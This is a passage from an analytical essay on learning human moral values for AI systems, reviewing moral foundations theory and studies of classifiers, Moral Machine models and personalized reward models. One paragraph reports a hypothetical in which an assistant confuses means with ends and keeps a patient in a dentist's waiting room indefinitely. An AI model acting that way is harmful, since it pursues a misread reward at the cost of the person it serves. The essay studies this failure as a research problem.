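Someone with average concern scores 0 in the first country and 1 in the second. The formula predicts objections of −0.4 and +0.4, although the two people feel the same. The average squared error is 0.2, four times the b² in the earlier example. The formula also understates the effect of concern within each country by a fifth.

Giving each country its own intercept would solve the problem here, because the learner has data on how people in both countries react to gelatin. It could not make this correction with only purity scores from the MFQ-2. A soft prior can let intercepts and loadings vary between groups while still sharing information across them, but it also requires judgments of actual cases from each group.

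Pooled data can mislead a learner about individuals too. Fear and avoidance are correlated across people, but *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research in which a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks that a learner can infer what people value in many new cases without relying on statistical patterns, because people's values depend on one another in a rational way. For example, he is confident that the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He has no record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he can assume that the cousin values his health and thinks scorpions are dangerous.

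In his formula, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus its expected effects on other things the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value connected with x if o happens, minus the same quantity if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. The impact of vaccination is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If the injection itself has a value of −2, she values vaccination at 8. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and she would not get vaccinated.

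A learner could also reason in the other direction, from Miriam's vaccination to her wish to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that a learner using common methods might record only that she finds vaccination rewarding, and so learn nothing about her reason.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm this confusion could do. A hypothetical patient values an ordinary day at 0, a day in the dentist's waiting room at −1 and a day of treatment at +20. Each visit takes one day of waiting and one of treatment, and about 100 ordinary days pass before she can be treated again, so her true average is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a day. An assistant sees her go willingly to the waiting room and wrongly scores waiting at +1. By its scores, the normal cycle is worth about 0.21 a day and waiting forever is worth 1 a day, so it keeps her in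 the waiting room, which is the worst possible outcome for her.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in a simple model like this one, even slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if treatment is valuable enough and the ordinary periods are long enough. They have no general theorem, but they expect similar trouble wherever people can easily repeat the means and can rarely reach the end. This supports de Font-Reaulx's demand that learners represent reasons. It also sets a high standard for his proposal, since a learner that separated means from ends almost correctly could still fail badly.

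His approach works best for the family that avoids pork if their reason is animal suffering. The assistant can then infer that they will object to veal, and that they may accept pork grown from cells if they believe no animal suffers. A fixed "care" category would not be enough to predict this, because the prediction depends on beliefs about farms and laboratories. If the family thinks eating pork is wrong in itself, the value lies in r(o), and the assistant can't infer it from anything more basic. It would have to learn the rule from them or from others who share their religion.

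The approach therefore still needs a list of basic values, and the foundations could supply one. If Gray is right that people condemn acts because they see harm in them, the formula might predict many moral judgments from a short list and a good model of people's beliefs. It will predict fewer if people hold many moral rules for their own sake.

De Font-Reaulx's method also has the problem of the unknown planner. Miriam may have been vaccinated to avoid the flu, to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted, and people don't always draw the right conclusions from their own values. De Font-Reaulx offers a conceptual argument and no experiment. Researchers could test the method by telling people something new, for example that a farm had found a way to raise pigs without suffering, and checking whether it predicted their changed judgments better than fixed categories did.

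### Predicting judgments and acting on them

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone enjoys smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health, even a perfect model of their values and beliefs would not settle whether an assistant should buy cigarettes for them.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen. Choices, rankings and corrections are facts about people, so a system that learns from them needs a further premise about which of them should guide its actions. According to the paper, assuming that people have a utility function and using data to fill in the details does not remove the need for such a premise, because the assumption is already a commitment about values.

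Using the foundations to decide how to act also requires a premise about what is right. Researchers might prove that purity is an innate mechanism found in every society, and a learner might use it to predict correctly that a village will condemn a marriage between castes. A matchmaking service would still have to decide whether to act on that prediction. Conversely, the assistant should respect the family's religious rule even if purity turns out to be an artefact of questionnaires.

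For the shopping assistant, the missing premise is that people may decide what food comes into their own kitchen, which is fairly uncontroversial. But a self-driving car affects strangers. Moral Machine scenarios vary the fitness and social status of the people at risk, so an accurate model could learn how much respondents favour athletes or doctors. The model's accuracy would be no reason to let a car use those preferences to decide whom to save.

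## Attempts to learn moral judgments with and without fixed categories

In theory, a learner with little data benefits from assuming a few categories, even if they are slightly wrong. The systems researchers have built differ widely in how much structure they assume. Some classify text by moral foundation. Others learn how much weight people give to each feature on a fixed list, and others infer the features from people's judgments.

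### Sorting text into foundations

Programs that label text by moral foundation have the most structure built in, because the builder fixes the categories and the program learns only which texts belong in each. Mformer, from 2023, is a language model adapted to reproduce the labels that human readers gave to tweets, Reddit comments and news articles.

Such programs tend to do worse on text unlike their training examples. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher score for a foundation to a text with that label than to a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared several programs with their own, CHARM, which adapts an open language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on 30% of the examples from Mformer's three sources, plus a smaller set of tweets in four languages. Readers of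 those tweets had also marked hate speech and the words that justified each label. The table includes MoVA, which uses a large language model to identify the foundations a text involves and needs no labelled examples.

| Text | Used to train | CHARM | Mformer | MoVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Both | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | Both | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| News articles | Both | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
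| Tweets in four languages | CHARM only | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Debate arguments | Neither | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Everyday social rules | Neither | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Moral rules for chatbot replies | Neither | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Psychologists' scenarios | Neither | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Instagram comments in Portuguese | Neither | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

On the five kinds of text that were new to both trained programs, CHARM averages 0.82 and Mformer 0.74. Part of the gap comes from the Portuguese Instagram comments, because only CHARM had trained on any text in that language. MoVA also averages 0.82, so a large language model can apparently apply the foundations to new material about as well as a program trained on thousands of labels.

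MoVA did best on scenarios that psychologists wrote to illustrate particular foundations, and much less well on everyday rules. We would expect this if the foundations are clear in texts written to illustrate them and blurred elsewhere. But the gap could have other causes. The scenarios have been public since 2015, so the language model's training data may include them, and the labels on the everyday rules may contain more mistakes.

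CHARM also uses a word list to score each text on the seven types from the theory of morality as cooperation, a rival to moral foundations theory. When Fu and Rizoiu removed these scores, performance on new English texts fell more than when they removed the hate-speech or justification data. For debate arguments, F1, a measure that balances missed labels against false alarms, dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. The scores may help CHARM recognize the foundations because both theories include loyalty to groups and respect for rank. Or they may help only because they add information about vocabulary. Fu and Rizoiu could test this by replacing the scores with seven from an unrelated word list, such as one about food and weather.

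All these tests treat foundation labels as the correct answers, so they can't show whether the categories are right. Foundation scores can still help with prediction. Fu and Rizoiu used CHARM to score tweets about COVID-19, then predicted which users repeatedly retweeted which others. The tweet writers' foundation scores alone gave an AUC of 0.84. But adding the moral scores to a model that already used other information, such as people's behaviour and past interactions, raised its AUC only from 0.90 to 0.92.

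### Questionnaires as "validated" tests

Alignment researchers also use the foundations to test language models, often by giving them the MFQ. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues write in *Position*, a position paper from August 2026, that the theory offers "validated instruments for measuring what people value". This is partly fair, because MFQ-2 scores correlate with religiosity, empathy and other things they should correlate with. But a reader could easily take "validated" to mean that the questionnaires measure a known set of separate concerns in everyone, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Kierans and colleagues also include liberty in their list of six foundations, but neither the MFQ nor the MFQ-2 measures it.

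Kierans and colleagues also warn against using foundation scores to measure moral reasoning. A high care score shows that someone treats harm as important, but not what they think should be done about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Both could get the same care score. In their view, a 2025 benchmark fails to measure moral reasoning, which it defines as weighing considerations and applying principles, because it scores models by their pattern of foundations.

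### Learning weights for a fixed list of features

Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine dates from 2018 and is very simple by current standards. It describes the people in each dilemma with 18 hand-picked features. A female doctor counts once towards "female" and once towards "doctor". The model adds up a respondent's weights for everyone whom each choice would save. It then turns U, the total for swerving minus the total for staying on course, into a probability:

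probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if swerving is ahead by 1, and 88% if it is ahead by 2.

Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model learns the group's average weights and which weights go together across the group. For example, Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to also highly value pregnant women. Suppose these two weights vary equally between people and correlate at 0.8. If someone's choices suggest that their weight on infants is one point above average, the best estimate of their weight on pregnant women is 0.8 points above average. The model can make this estimate even if none of the person's observed choices involved a pregnant woman.

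Factor analysts look for the same kind of information, but this model doesn't require a preset number of feature groups. It estimates all 153 correlations between the 18 weights, starting from a mild assumption that they are small. A builder who assumed the foundations would instead specify in advance which weights belong together.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people. They also compared two simpler models that used the same weights for everyone. The model that weighted shared features predicted choices better than the one that gave each of the 20 characters, such as "female doctor", its own weight. This fits the theory that structure helps when data are scarce, because even the largest sample had only 1,024 training judgments. The full Moral Machine collection has roughly 40 million, according to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). With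 that much data, the shared-feature model might predict choices less well than the model with separate weights.

The form of the model is also an assumption. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that Kim and colleagues assume that respondents decide in a utilitarian way. But people are much more willing to save several others from a runaway trolley by flipping a switch than by pushing someone into its path. A model that counts only who survives would predict the same answer in both cases. The Moral Machine can't reveal this difference because the only choice it offers is whether a car should swerve. It also provides little evidence about the foundations, because every dilemma is about who dies.

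### Learning from which acts seem alike

A learner does not need a list of features if it knows which acts people find similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* with a bandit task, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and finds out how good an option is only by trying it.

Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, loyalty and popularity. For each quality, the learner took 1,000 turns, each time choosing one of ten actions and receiving a reward close to that action's average human rating.

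The learner's only information about the actions was how similar each pair was. Suppose it has tried stealing the quarter, which scored 10, and buying a coffee, which scored 80. It has never tried refusing to pay a taxi driver, but this has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing the quarter and 0.2 to buying a coffee. A weighted average predicts a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24, so the learner can avoid cheating the driver without trying it first.

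After learning from 25 of the actions, the learner had to choose among the other 25 without further learning. The table compares learners that used human similarity ratings with learners that treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. A bad choice is an action rated below 50.

| Quality | Average rating, human similarity | Bad choices, human similarity | Average rating, text length | Bad choices, text length |
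|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 85.4 | 3 | 51.1 | 430 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 75 | 47.9 | 547 |
| Morality | 71.3 | 18 | 51.6 | 438 |
| Loyalty | 59.6 | 266 | 39.4 | 641 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 410 | 39.6 | 562 |

Length is a poor guide to morality, so Wynn and colleagues also tried similarities from 20 language models. The closer these were to people's, the better the learner generally did on new actions. The correlation between this closeness and the learner's average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.60 for loyalty and 0.35 for fairness. Of the ten qualities, only difficulty did not show this pattern, perhaps because what is difficult depends on the person.

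The evidence that learning also becomes safer is mixed. While still learning about morality, learners with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards but made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). Wynn and colleagues explain that the additional bad choices scored only just below 50 and that very bad ones became rarer. When they had nine chat models play the game from the written descriptions, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.10, presumably because most models hardly ever chose a bad action.

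The same similarity ratings helped the learner with qualities as different as loyalty and popularity, without needing a list of foundations. But people may find two acts similar partly because both seem mean, in which case the ratings already contain some moral judgment. All 50 actions came from a collection about justice, and none involved forbidden food or sex. Collecting human ratings soon becomes impractical, since 50 actions make 1,225 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. A builder would need a language model to supply most of the ratings, and even the best model's ratings in this study had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's.

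### Finding dimensions in preferences

Companies train chatbots partly with reward models, programs that score a response by how much people would like it. A standard reward model gives a response the same score for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead give each response several scores, R₁, R₂ and so on, and each person their own weights:

personal score = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

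This method closely resembles a factor model, except that the program uses many people's choices between responses to learn what the scores measure. For a new person, it keeps the scoring fixed and learns only that person's weights.

| Data | Comparisons per new person | Accuracy, one score for everyone | Accuracy, personal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots, 643 new people | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
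| Summaries of Reddit posts, 20 new people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 new simulated users, most diverse setting | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The results from simulated users are weak evidence about human values. Each user was a mixture of ten existing reward models, so the structure was again built into the data and ten dimensions were bound to be enough. The first result is much more impressive, because the conversations come from a collection with participants from 75 countries and the program had so few choices from each person to learn from. Its accuracy also rose with more choices per person, which suggests that the personal weights help.

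But accurate predictions do not reveal what the dimensions are. Suppose a user's rating of a response is twice its detail plus its warmth. A program could use detail and warmth as its dimensions, with weights of 2 and 1. It would make the same predictions using "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This rules out some sets of dimensions but may leave more than one.

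Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used a method that does pick out one set of directions. They took 550,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair preferred and the other rejected. GPT models had supplied some of the preferences. The smallest language model they used represents each response as a list of 2,048 numbers. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. They then found the directions in which these differences varied most, each at right angles to the others.

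Luo and colleagues found little benefit in using more than 100 of the 2,048 directions. Some directions were partly interpretable. One predicted preferences about humour with 96% accuracy, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model, but it was also among the best at predicting preferences about user-friendliness. Another was the best predictor for both storytelling and creative language. The study did not look for the moral foundations, and of its test categories, only safety comes close to a foundation, that of care. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each direction by hand or work with psychologists.

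The directions also depend little on what people prefer, and mainly describe how chatbot responses differ from one another. If everyone had preferred the other response in each pair, every difference would change sign, but the directions of greatest variation would be the same. Preferences matter when the program weights the directions for a new user. They also matter indirectly, because Luo and colleagues took the lists of numbers mostly from existing reward models.

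Even random dimensions can improve predictions, as a control in the same study shows. Given five examples from each category, the 100 chosen directions predicted preferences with 90.0% accuracy in the smallest model, up from 71.4% with a single score. But 100 random directions reached 84.8%, almost three quarters of the improvement. In a larger model, the better of two random sets achieved just over a third of the improvement. The chosen directions were clearly better than random ones, but good predictions alone don't show that a system has found real divisions in people's values.

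The number 100 depends on which prompts and responses are in the data, so it isn't an estimate of how many human values there are either. If people had compared only recipes, the main directions might concern length and spiciness. If one comparison in a thousand involved religious duty, it would add so little variation that it might not appear among the first 100 directions, however much some people cared about it.

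### A test on the same judgments

None of these studies compares, on the same moral judgments, a learner given the foundations with one given dimensions found from data. That comparison would be far more informative to someone building such a system than separate successes on different tasks.

Researchers could start with acts that nobody chose to fit a theory, such as those from the phone study and the Reddit forum. People in several countries would each judge a few hundred of them. The learners would differ only in how they describe the acts:

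| Learner | Description of each act |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Ratings on the six foundations, from people who are not otherwise in the study |
| Learned dimensions | Six dimensions found from other participants' judgments |
| Arbitrary categories | Six categories unrelated to morality, such as where the act happened |
| Combined | The foundations and the learned dimensions together |

Each learner would use the same kind of soft prior, train on the same 10, 50 or 200 judgments from a new person, and predict the rest. If the foundations did hardly better than the arbitrary categories, there would be little reason to use them. If they predicted best with 10 judgments but not with 200, they would be a useful starting point that the learner should gradually abandon. The combined learner would show whether the foundations contain anything useful that the learned dimensions miss.

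The most informative version would leave a whole topic out of training. For example, researchers could remove every act involving food, so that the learned dimensions reflect no judgments about it, then test how well the learners predict what people think of eating pork. If purity is a real kind, the foundation learner should be able to use a person's views on sex and the treatment of corpses to help predict their views on pork, and it should do better than a learner given only how religious the person is.
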